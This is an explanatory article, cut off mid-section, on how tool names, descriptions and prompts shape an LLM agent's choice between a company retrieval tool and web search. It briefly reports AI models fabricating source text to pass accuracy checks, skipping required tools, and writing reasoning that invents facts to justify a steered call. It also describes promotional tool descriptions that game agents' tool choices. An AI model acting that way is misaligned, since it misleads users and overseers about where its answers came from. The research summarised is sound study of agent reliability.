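# How system prompts and tool schemas steer an agent's choice between a custom retrieval tool and generic search

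## Agents, tools and the two kinds of search

A language-model agent is a language model that can call tools, read their results and call more tools before it answers. A company that wants its agent to draw on its own documents can add a custom retrieval tool, which is a search endpoint for one collection, such as company policies or an indexed codebase. The same agent often has generic search too, which may be web search or the shell commands grep and find, which look for text and files on a computer. By default the model chooses between them for each question, and developers sometimes find that it keeps choosing generic search or answers without searching at all.

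A company assistant might have two tools, `policy_search` for the company's internal HR policies and `web_search` for the public web. An employee asks, "How many days of parental leave do I get?" Suppose the company grants 120 days and national law guarantees 70. The right answer is 120, and it appears only in the internal policies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a question about "our company's PTO policy" (paid time off) should go to internal documents and one about yesterday's Federal Reserve announcement should go to web search. The PTO question is easier to route because it mentions the company, which the employee's question about parental leave does not.

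### The tool-calling loop

A language model on its own "can only produce text", as Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, puts it. Everything else falls to the harness, the software around the model that assembles the prompt, runs the tool calls and returns the results. When the assistant works as intended, the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a definition of each tool, and the employee's question.
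2. The model generates text. It can write an answer, or it can write a tool call, which consists of the name `policy_search` and some arguments, here `{"query": "parental leave entitlement"}`.
3. The harness recognises the call and runs the search.
4. The harness appends the call and its result to the context, meaning all the text the model has to work from, and sends the whole of it to the model again.
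5. The model decides again. It may search the policies once more, switch to `web_search`, or write the final answer. The loop ends when it makes no further call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's function-calling guide describe the same round trip between the model and the developer's code. The model never accesses the policy collection directly. Claude, Anthropic's model, receives only the schema the developer provided and the results the developer's code returned. Even if the index is excellent, a model given a vague tool definition has only that definition to go on, at least until the first result comes back.

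Step 5 matters as much as step 2, because the agent chooses a tool again after every result. Bolin (2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a poor result from `policy_search` stays in the model's context for later tool choices until the harness condenses the history to save room.

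Anthropic runs its platform's web search on its own servers, in an inner loop, and a single request can trigger several searches before the developer's harness receives any response. The harness therefore usually receives no record of those searches until the model has already written its answer.

### What the model reads about a tool

A tool definition, or tool schema, is the means by which the model learns that a tool exists. For a Claude model, the developer of the company assistant might send this list:

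```json
[
  {
    "name": "policy_search",
    "description": "Searches HR policies.",
    "input_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "query": {
          "type": "string",
          "description": "What to look for"
        }
      },
      "required": ["query"]
    }
  },
  { "type": "web_search_20260209", "name": "web_search" }
]
```

The name is the label the model writes to call the tool. The description explains in free text what the tool does and when to use it. The description here is deliberately short, though Anthropic advises at least three or four sentences. The input schema lists the parameters in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields an input may have and their types. This tool has one parameter, a required string. OpenAI's format has the same core parts but calls the input schema `parameters`.

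The second entry, `web_search`, has no description. It is a built-in tool, supplied by the model's maker or the harness, and Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* shows it switched on with just a type and a name. The developer therefore writes a description only for the custom retrieval tool. Outsiders can read the maker's description in the case of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the models' prompt format introduces the browser's search function with this line: "Searches for information related to `query` and displays `topn` results." The line doesn't limit the function to any subject, so a model could match it to almost any question, including one about parental leave.

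The developer does not have to write the definition of `policy_search`. A supplier of HR software might offer the tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes as an open standard for connecting AI systems with data sources. Under the MCP specification, the harness sends a `tools/list` request to an outside server and gets back tool definitions, each with a name, an input schema and usually a description. To run a tool, it sends `tools/call`. MCP is very widely used, with close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, according to the announcement of the 28 July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

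An MCP tool appears in the same list as the agent's other tools. Bolin shows a sample list from Codex that contains the shell tool (through which a model can run grep), OpenAI's web search and a weather tool from an MCP server. The weather tool's name refers to a forecast, but its description refers to alerts for a US state, and its parameters are a latitude and a longitude. This is only an illustration in a blog post, but a model given such a tool in practice would have to decide whether to use it based on that inconsistent information.

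### One text for tools and instructions

The model reads the tool list as part of its system prompt. In *Define tools*, Anthropic publishes the template its servers use to turn a request into a single system prompt. The prompt opens with a statement that the model has "access to a set of tools" for answering the user's question. The rules for formatting a call come next, followed by the tool definitions in JSON Schema, the developer's system prompt, and finally the tool configuration.

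For the company assistant, the model receives one text that contains "Searches HR policies." and, some lines further down, perhaps "You are a friendly assistant for our staff." If the developer adds "Look up questions about leave in `policy_search`", the model has to connect that sentence with the tool definition above it. The template doesn't rank the tools or match questions to them. Some models have a separate setting that can force or forbid a call, but by default the model chooses based on the text.

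OpenAI's models get their tools in much the same way. OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message, in a syntax the model knows from training, and bills the developer for their length like any other input. The full gpt-oss format is public. Each function becomes a type declaration, with its description as a comment on the line above. The developer's instructions and custom functions share one message, while the built-in browser tool goes in the system message. The system message takes priority when instructions conflict, but that isn't evidence that the model prefers the tools listed there.

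### Where the custom tool drops out

The model could get the parental-leave question wrong by calling `web_search`, finding a government page on employment law, and telling the employee, with a link, that the entitlement is 70 days. That is the statutory minimum, but this employee is owed 120 days. This error is a bypass, in which the agent uses generic search or no search when the custom retrieval tool was the right choice. The opposite error is over-triggering, in which the agent calls a tool for requests that the tool is wrong for, as when the assistant looks up tomorrow's weather in the HR policies.

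A model may bypass the custom tool because it never sees the tool. The MCP specification lets a server return only the tools that the caller's permissions allow, so an assistant with the wrong credentials receives a list without `policy_search`. Some harnesses also use deferred loading, which withholds a tool's full definition until the model looks it up. If the model has only `web_search` in its prompt, using it is a sensible choice, and the fault is in the tool list.

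A model that sees both the custom retrieval tool and generic search can still pick the wrong one. OpenAI's *Using tools* describes the ordinary case for web search, in which the user wants information from after the model's training and the model typically searches the web for it. An employer's leave policy is probably missing from the training data too, but the model can recognize that the answer has to come from outside and still not know which tool should fetch it. Tool names can make the choice harder. The MCP specification warns that two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, and recommends that harnesses tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix.

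The model may also try the custom tool and then abandon it. Suppose the company files its rules under "family leave" and the first search for "parental leave" returns nothing. At step 5 of the loop, the agent could reword the query, or it could search the web, find the government page at once, and stop there.

Finally, the model may answer from memory. A model trained on the plentiful public text about parental-leave law can produce a plausible number without searching. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how often models skip a tool they need. The benchmark has 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate for which the model must call a tool, and in each the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model has probably memorised. The system prompt explained when to call a tool, but the models were free not to call one. Across 19 models, the share of these tasks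 without a valid call ranged from 11.8% for Grok-4.3 to 28.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Malformed calls count as skips, so these figures are upper bounds on how often the models answered from memory. None of the 19 is among the strongest models of late 2026.

Soni distinguishes skipping from calling the right tool and then ignoring the result, which Llama-3.1-8B did on 30% of the tasks. An assistant with this second fault would fetch the company's policy, find 120 days in it, and still report 70. Changing its choice of tool would not help. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) distinguishes failures similarly and includes another variant, in which an agent identifies the correct tool but never calls it.

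These cases need different fixes, and a developer can partly distinguish them using the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. If a call to `policy_search` is followed by one to `web_search`, the agent tried the custom tool and then abandoned it. If the trace opens with `web_search` or contains no tool calls, the model may have passed over `policy_search` or may never have known about it. The developer can tell which only by checking the list of tool definitions that the harness sent.

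The employee has no such record, and a fluent answer can hide the failure because "70 days", with a link to a government website, is well phrased, properly sourced and true of the law. Automatic checks on answers can also miss the problem. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes tests at the chipmaker Infineon of models for a service that extracts figures from component datasheets. One model passed the accuracy check on every claim without opening a single datasheet, and it invented source text to go with its figures. Only the log of tool calls revealed this. A harness setting meant to enforce the answer format had blocked the model from starting a tool call. The correct figures may not have come from memory, because a later code review found two channels through which the agent's prompt had leaked the graded answers.

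*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a smaller example in which the agent could have used the tool. Among traces with perfect scores on τ², a benchmark that checks the final database state and the agent's closing message, it found 11 instances in which the agent did arithmetic in prose instead of using the calculator its instructions required. Skipping the calculator does not affect the score if the result is correct.

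A wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the agent chose the wrong tool. In *WorkSurface-Bench*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,151 workplace questions that called for documents, tables, file-dependency graphs or a mixture of these, and scored the choice of source separately from the answer. When the researchers confined the agents to the right sources, the four models tested scored 98.7 to 99.8 out of 100 for choosing sources, but 56.1% to 75.3% for their answers.

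## How the model picks a tool

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a score for every possible next token, and these scores determine how likely each one is to be chosen. The model writes tool calls the same way it writes prose, and the choice between `policy_search` and `web_search` becomes final when it writes a tool's name.

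### From scores to choices

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the possible continuations have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, then continuation $i$ has the probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

Only the differences between scores matter. Each extra point multiplies a continuation's odds against any rival by $e$, or about 2.7.

The table below applies this to the parental-leave question. It uses invented scores and simplifies the whole decision to one choice among three continuations. Suppose a fuller description of `policy_search` raises that tool's score by 2.

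| Continuation | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `web_search` | 2 | 67% | 2 | 26% |
| `policy_search` | 1 | 24% | 3 | 71% |
| no call | 0 | 9% | 0 | 4% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

The rewording changes the usual choice because `web_search` was only one point ahead on this question. On a question where it was six points ahead, the same rewording would raise the chance of the model choosing `policy_search` from about 0.2% to 1.8%, and the developer would probably notice no change.

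Models usually sample, which means they draw each token at random according to these probabilities. With a 71% chance of picking the right tool, the assistant would still miss the policies in about three runs out of ten, and the chance of ten good runs in a row would be only 3%. A developer who tries the question once after the change and sees the right call has learned little. Greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token, would remove this variation, but before the change it would have picked `web_search` every time.

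Real models pick a tool token by token rather than scoring whole tools in one step. In Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, a special marker opens each tool call, so the model chooses whether to call a tool before it chooses which one. Tool names often take several tokens. `search_policies` and `search_web` would probably share their first token, in which case the model would choose between them at a later token.

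### Whether to call anything

A single word can decide whether the model calls a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb, such as "write" and "discuss". They kept only the pairs in which the verb changed whether the model called a tool, so the effect will be less regular in everyday use. Across 200 such pairs, the score of the marker that opens a call averaged 32.3 with verbs like "write" and 25.1 with verbs like "discuss", a difference of about seven points, compared with two in the toy example.

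The rest of the prompt also affects whether the model calls a tool. With a neutral request, the model had an 85% probability of opening a call. This fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the instructions on how to format a call. When they removed everything except those instructions and the request, including the tool definition, the probability rose to nearly 100%, and even requests to "discuss" something led to a call. The formatting instructions seem to push the model strongly towards calling a tool, and the tool definition helps it avoid doing so when the request doesn't need one.

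Gong and colleagues also located this decision inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each layer updates a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers for each token. The model computes the scores from the final layer's hidden state. The researchers took the average difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of request and added it to the model's hidden states during customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 available tools. The model then called a tool at 70% of the points where it would otherwise have written text. Adding a random change of the same size had no effect.

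Getting a model to call tools more often does not necessarily make it choose the right one. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a similar intervention on several models that had search, a calculator and Python. The intervention changed how often the models called a tool, but how they divided their calls between tools depended on the model. Gemma and gpt-oss rarely chose Python at any strength of the intervention and sent most questions about strings and dates to search or the calculator. If prompts work the same way, an instruction that encourages tool use without saying which tool to use could lead the company assistant to run more web searches but no more policy searches.

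### Reading and steering the choice between tools

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which tool a model picks. In its main experiments, the prompt lists the tools, gives the user's request and begins the answer with the opening of a tool call. The model then writes a tool name, so it can't decline to call a tool or reason first.

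The researchers represented each tool by a tool vector. They took two or three requests that should lead to the tool, ran the model on each, and recorded the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the prompt. The tool vector is the average of these hidden states:

$$v_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_t^{(j)}$$

For `policy_search`, the examples might be a question about sick pay and one about travel expenses. To predict the tool for a new request, the researchers compared the request's hidden state with every tool vector and picked the tool whose vector pointed in the most similar direction.

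This readout was tested on 15 made-up tools with clearly different purposes. After the researchers subtracted what all the hidden states had in common, it found the right tool for 94% to 98% of requests in three models, compared with 7% for random guessing. It did much worse on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, where it found the right tool for 53% to 74% of requests. The same models wrote the right name 90% to 95% of the time, and a small text encoder that saw only the request scored 81%.

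The readout might therefore reflect the topic of the request and carry little information about the model's own choice. Wu and colleagues tested this with requests for which shuffling the tool list changed the model's answer. In Gemma 3 4B, the readout matched the model's answer under the same list order 172 times and its answer under the other order 75 times. In Qwen 3 4B the two counts were equal, and in Llama 3.1 8B the difference was too small to pass a test the researchers had fixed in advance. The evidence that the readout follows the choice itself is therefore clear only for Gemma.

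The steering experiments are more convincing because they change the choice. To move the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, the researchers added a scaled difference between the two tool vectors to the hidden state at the end of the prompt:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(v_b - v_a)$$

In the main experiment, the researchers used $\alpha = 0.7$, made the change once, and let the model write the rest as usual. They tested eight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They tried all 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools, which included `get_weather`, `search` and `send_email`, with requests they had not used to compute the vectors. Without steering, the models chose the tool that the request called for 80% to 100% of the time.

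| Setting | Models | Calls that named the target tool | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 made-up tools | 8 | 56–78% | 0–1% without steering |
| Airline, retail and web-API tools, newly worded requests | 8 | 31–53% | 0.2–1.6% with a random vector |
| One call in a stored customer-service conversation | 3 | 31–43% | at most 0.2% with a random vector |
| 150 tools | 3 | 20–25% | 0.7% by uniform guessing |

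Many of the failures came from the tools' names. Four of the 15 names begin with `get`, and steering at the last layer affects only the first token the model writes. When the researchers steered a weather request towards `get_news`, the model wrote "get", which it would have written anyway, and then finished the name as `get_weather`. For this reason, steering at the last layer could not switch the tool in 45 of the 210 pairs. The three strongest models switched tools in 161 to 163 of the remaining 165.

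At the last layer, steering does little more than raise the score of the target's name, like the two extra points in the toy example. Writing the first token of the target's name for the model worked at least as well. In the middle layers, however, steering switched the choice for 51 to 140 of the 210 pairs in the three models examined closely, while a vector built only to raise the name's score switched it for 2 to 63. Part of the choice therefore forms before the model computes the names' scores.

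Most of these switches were to the wrong tool for the request, so the percentages measure control over the choice but not its quality. When Wu and colleagues replaced the model's tool with the one the readout selected in 20 live airline tasks, changes in the success rate ranged from −30 to +5 percentage points across five models, and none was statistically significant. A developer who uses a hosted model normally can't edit its hidden states but can edit the prompt, and every word of the prompt affects those states.

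### Can the hidden state reveal a wrong choice?

A harness could stop a bad tool call if it had a warning before running it. Wu and colleagues tested the gap between the two closest tool vectors as a warning, on the theory that a small gap means a mistake is likely. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked wrong call looks riskier than a randomly picked right one. Chance performance is 0.5, and the gap scored 0.74 to 0.79. But each model had made only 10 to 19 errors, nearly all on tool lists where several tools had example requests. Predicting errors only from whether a list was of this kind, without using any model, gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the gap's AUROC fell to 0.51 to 0.63.

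In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) got better results with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states at the end of a written call. They ran 18 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and set aside the least accurate. For most of the remaining models, the probes scored above 0.80 at most layers, and they worked better in larger models. The errors included invented names and wrong argument values, but no category was specific to calling a real tool when another listed tool was right. It is unclear how well such a probe would catch an agent searching the web instead of the HR policies.

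An easier check is to repeat the request and see whether the tool calls agree. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared this check with a classifier on hidden states in three models. The classifier was right 73% to 86% of the time, and the repetition check about 94%. Disagreement almost always meant a bad call, but for Qwen-7B the check caught fewer than half of the bad calls. Softmax may explain the missed calls, since a model that gives the wrong tool a probability of 95% will usually repeat the mistake.

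Hidden states can also contain a useful signal that the model doesn't act on. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts a tool as necessary for a model if the model failed a question at least once in ten attempts without it. By that measure, four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters called a tool they didn't need, or skipped one they did, on 31% to 42% of factual questions. Probes could often detect from the hidden states whether a tool was needed, though less reliably on these questions than on arithmetic. Most of the mismatches arose when the model's action didn't match that signal. An assistant may therefore answer the leave question from memory even though its hidden state indicates that it should search.

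### Models that reason before they call

Large reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, but they still write the tool's name token by token, so the softmax account holds for them too. Their reasoning becomes part of the text from which the scores are computed, so a line such as "this depends on the employer's own policy" could make `policy_search` almost certain. The steering percentages are much less likely to carry over, because Wu and colleagues worked mainly with small models, single-turn requests and fixed tool lists, and a model that reasons at length has many chances to move away from the choice an early push favored.

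Some evidence suggests that reasoning changes the decision to call a tool less often than it appears to. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether they would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks. This alone is weak evidence, since the request may make the decision easy to guess. The researchers therefore also steered the hidden states, which at the strongest setting flipped 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction.

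The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was `set_volume`. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, its reasoning included "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and it called the tool. On one benchmark, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made this model call a tool. They judged that in 53 of these, the reasoning had invented facts, parameter values or user intentions to justify the call. These tests concern whether to call a tool, and nobody appears to have run the same test on a large model choosing between two search tools.

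*BiasBusters* (2025), a benchmark of bias between equivalent tools, allowed models one reasoning step before the choice. A preliminary look found that they often didn't explain why they picked a particular tool. The real cause may also be something that no one would think to mention. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent whose rate of needless searches on maths problems rose by up to 39 percentage points when the prompt contained an irrelevant tag.

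Very large models also omit some influences on their answers from their reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, hints about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. When an answer followed the hint, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to do so. All 15 models recorded this decision less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the hint came from a tool result than when it came from the user. The study didn't test tool choice, but an agent that turns to web search because of an earlier result might similarly leave that result out of its reasoning.

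Models' explanations of their answers are still somewhat useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of an answer helps a second model predict how the first will respond to a slightly altered question. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at identifying edits that would change their own decisions. However, prompting the models with rationales made their explanations more like human ones but less faithful.

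A developer can test the reason an assistant gives for choosing a tool. If the assistant says it searched the web because the question was about employment law, the developer can reword the question as "How many days of parental leave does our company give?" and run both versions several times. If the assistant searches the web just as often for both, the stated reason was probably wrong or incomplete.

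## What tool names, descriptions and parameters change

A developer can rewrite a custom tool's name, description, parameters and any example inputs. For instance, the description can specify whose policies a tool named `policy_search` covers, which the name doesn't show. Researchers have mostly tested how much these fields matter by giving models several tools that do the same job and changing the wording.

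### Choosing between tools that do the same job

*BiasBusters* measured which tool a model picks when any of several would do. The researchers took services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and sorted them into ten groups of five, such as five weather services or five that identify the language of a text. Each group had 100 requests that any of its five services could handle, so an unbiased model would pick each service 20% of the time. The researchers ran every request five times, rotating the list of services so that each came first once.

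They measured bias as the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. If tool $i$ out of $K$ tools receives a share $P_i$ of the calls, the bias is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

With five tools, $\delta$ is 0 for an even split and 0.8 if one tool gets every call. If one service gets 57% of the calls and the other four share the rest equally, $\delta$ is 0.37. The researchers calculated $\delta$ once for the services and once for the positions in the list.

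| Model | Bias between services | Bias between list positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 |

All seven models clearly preferred some services to others. For geocoding, which turns addresses into coordinates, the models sent most of their calls to the same service, and some services got ten times as many calls as equivalent ones. Five of the models largely agreed on which services they favored. When no service stood out, the models relied more on list order and tended to pick tools near the top. DeepSeek had a position bias of 0.50, the value that would result if one position received 70% of the calls.

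A developer can therefore list `policy_search` before `web_search`, which takes almost no work, but how much this would help is hard to predict. In a smaller test with Qwen3 235B and sentiment-analysis services, the researchers cut the list to two tools, and both kinds of bias varied widely depending on which two they kept. Larger Qwen3 models were less biased than smaller ones, and all seven models in the table are well behind the best models of late 2026.

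### The description

To find out which field drove these preferences, the researchers scrambled or swapped parts of the tool definitions and measured how many choices shifted for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5. Scrambling everything had the largest effect. For Gemini, scrambling the tool and parameter descriptions shifted 45% of choices, scrambling only the description of the most popular service in each group shifted 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services shifted 34%. Changing names had smaller and less consistent effects, and scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the smallest. GPT-3.5's choices shifted less overall, but descriptions also affected them most.

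These averages cover groups with very different results. In one group, swapping two services' descriptions also swapped their popularity, while in another the same swap changed almost nothing.

The researchers also tried to predict each service's popularity from seven features, including its age, the length of its description and the number of promotional words. The best predictor was how closely the service's description matched the requests in meaning. The correlation was 0.41 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 50 services. Length and promotional words predicted very little. Together, the seven features explained between 14% and 39% of the variation in popularity, depending on the model.

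For the company assistant, this suggests the description should use the terms employees use. The description "Searches HR policies." shares no words with the question "How many days of parental leave do I get?", and one that mentions parental leave would match more closely.

Some of the unexplained variation may come from training. The researchers continued to train Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of references to one language-identification service. The model chose that service 0.6% of the time before this training, 12.2% a third of the way through, and 12.8% at the end. Exposure clearly mattered, but the model still chose the service less often than the 20% that an even split would give.

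In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a tool description effective. For each of ten kinds of MCP server, they wrote several descriptions that were good or poor in one respect, and kept the code the same. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers, so GPT-4o mini had to choose without meaningful names. A clear account of what the tool does and when to use it raised the tool's selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy added 8.8 percentage points, and complete information about parameters, return values and side effects added 5.9.

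The phrase "when to use it" is important for the parental-leave question. The assistant can probably infer that HR policies cover leave, but it may not infer that it should look there first even though the employee didn't mention the company.

### Repairing poor descriptions

Many published tool descriptions give as little detail as "Searches HR policies." *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. The full description of PayPal's `create_invoice` tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six components, and a component with an average score below 3 counted as a defect.

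| Component | What it should provide | Descriptions with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does | 56.0% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use it | 89.3% |
| Limitations | Where it fails or does less well | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | What each input means | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | At least three or four sentences, more for complex tools | 79.1% |
| Examples | Sample uses | 77.9% |

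Overall, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect. This is a strict standard, since an otherwise clear description could fail for having no examples. It is more worrying that 56% had an unclear purpose. Descriptions from official servers, run by companies such as GitHub and Microsoft, were not significantly better than those from volunteers.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in areas such as finance, navigation and web search. To keep the model from making up examples, they ran the tools by hand and gave it the logs. The rewritten descriptions scored close to 5 on every component. Agents that used them completed more tasks, but most also took many more steps.

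| Model | Tasks completed, before → after | Average steps, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% → 26.0% | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% → 21.2% | 9.5 → 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. Results got worse in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area, including web search with GLM-4.5, where the success rate fell from 27% to 18%.

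The comparison is most reliable for Qwen3-Next, the only model the researchers ran with both sets of descriptions. Its gain was statistically significant. For the other three models, they took the "before" figures from the benchmark's original publication, and for web search they also had to switch to a different Google search server. GLM-4.5's drop could therefore have come from the new server.

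Qwen3-Next was also the only model that needed fewer steps and the only one given shorter descriptions. Because its context window was small, its descriptions covered only the purpose, guidelines and limitations. The shorter text may have reduced the number of steps, or the model may have just reacted differently.

Another test suggests that some parts of a description can lower an agent's success rate. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 40% of the time with the original descriptions, 57.5% with the full rewrites, and 67.5% with rewrites that included only the purpose and guidelines. For a stock-price tool, the guidelines included a useful tip to set the end date one day later than expected, while the limitations included the confusing line "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". On navigation tasks, however, the full rewrites did best, with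 a success rate of 31%, compared with 20% for the purpose and guidelines alone. A developer who has a model rewrite descriptions should read the result and test it on the agent's own tasks.

MCP-Universe scores whether the agent completes the task. A better description could raise that score by helping the model fill in the parameters, even if it chooses the same tools as before. The gains therefore don't show how often rewriting a description would stop the agent from bypassing the custom retrieval tool.

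### Wording that wins without a better tool

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that rewording a tool's description can greatly change how often models call it. They gave models pairs of tools with the same function and parameters, and edited the description of one. They ran each pair in both orders because models tended to prefer whichever tool came first. The edits included claims that the tool was the most effective one for the job and that its developers actively maintained it. The right edits made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B call a tool more than ten times as often as the same tool with its original description. The paper later appeared at a conference as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*.

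The tools in each pair did exactly the same thing, so the edited one was chosen more often without being any better. Wang and colleagues found something similar with honest descriptions. Among competing servers that did the same job, the one whose description met the researchers' standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from an even split.

A developer who adds tools from outside suppliers should read the description of every tool on the list, because changing one description can make the assistant call another tool less often. For example, if a supplier describes its document-search tool as "the best source for any workplace question", the assistant might use it for questions about leave, even though the company's policies are stored somewhere else.

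Describing which questions `policy_search` is for should be safer than writing "Always use this tool first" in its description. When the other tool is `web_search`, that blanket claim might raise the score of `policy_search` for questions about the weather as well as questions about leave. The experiment with identical tools couldn't reveal this kind of over-triggering, because neither choice could be wrong.

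*BiasBusters* tested a remedy that keeps persuasive wording out of the final choice. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, first picks out the tools that could handle the request, and the harness then chooses one of them at random. The researchers tested the first step on 1,000 requests, each with eight tools, of which two to five were suitable. The model found 89% of the suitable tools, and 99.6% of the tools it picked were suitable. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's bias between services fell from 0.34 to 0.11, and its bias between positions from 0.42 to 0.08.

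This works well for five weather services, but it could make the company assistant worse. If the smaller model selected both the HR policies and the web as possible sources for a question about leave, the harness would search the web half the time. The developer could keep the first step and replace the random choice, for example by having the smaller model pick the one source that contains the company's own rules.

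### The name

A tool's name can strongly affect whether a small model calls it correctly. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models often call tools that don't exist, because they generate a plausible name for the job instead of the one on the list. The researchers addressed this by renaming the tools to match the names the models tend to generate.

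Their method, PA-Tool, shows the model a tool's description and has it suggest 32 names. It then picks the name that has the most close variants among the other suggestions, on the theory that the model knows this pattern well from training. For each suggestion $s_i$, the method counts

$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\left[d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\right]$$

$d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest suggestion. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The suggestion with the highest count becomes the new name.

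Llama-3.1-8B, for example, renamed `Figlet`, a tool that converts text into ASCII lettering, to `ascii_converter`. On a test of choosing between similar tools, new names raised this model's accuracy from 61.5% to 70.4%. Across the tool-selection tasks in the same benchmark, it invented 80% fewer tool names and confused tools with similar functions 24% less often. Choosing `web_search` over `policy_search` is closer to the second kind of error.

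Developers may get most of this benefit by renaming tools by hand. With names written by two PhD-level annotators with software experience, the model scored 69.3% on the same test. In a blind comparison, three people with software experience preferred PA-Tool's names about half the time and the original names about 10% of the time. PA-Tool sometimes lost useful detail, as when it renamed `ProductComparison` to `compare_options`.

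Larger models gained less on average, though GPT-4.1 mini improved by 12 percentage points on tasks that required several tools. This fits the small effect of names in *BiasBusters*, which tested mostly larger models and usually kept the descriptions readable when it changed the names.

A name should also distinguish the tool from others on the list. When an agent uses several services, Anthropic recommends starting each tool's name with the service it belongs to, as in `github_list_prs` and `slack_send_message`. Repeated names are common on MCP servers. Wang and colleagues found 7,894 cases among the 10,831 servers they collected, often with generic names such as `read_file` or `get_data`. A repeated name causes problems only when one agent loads two tools that share it.

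`policy_search` is a reasonable name because it uses ordinary words and its first word distinguishes it from `web_search`. If the company later adds a search over its IT security policies, `hr_policy_search` and `it_policy_search` would be better names.

### Parameters and examples

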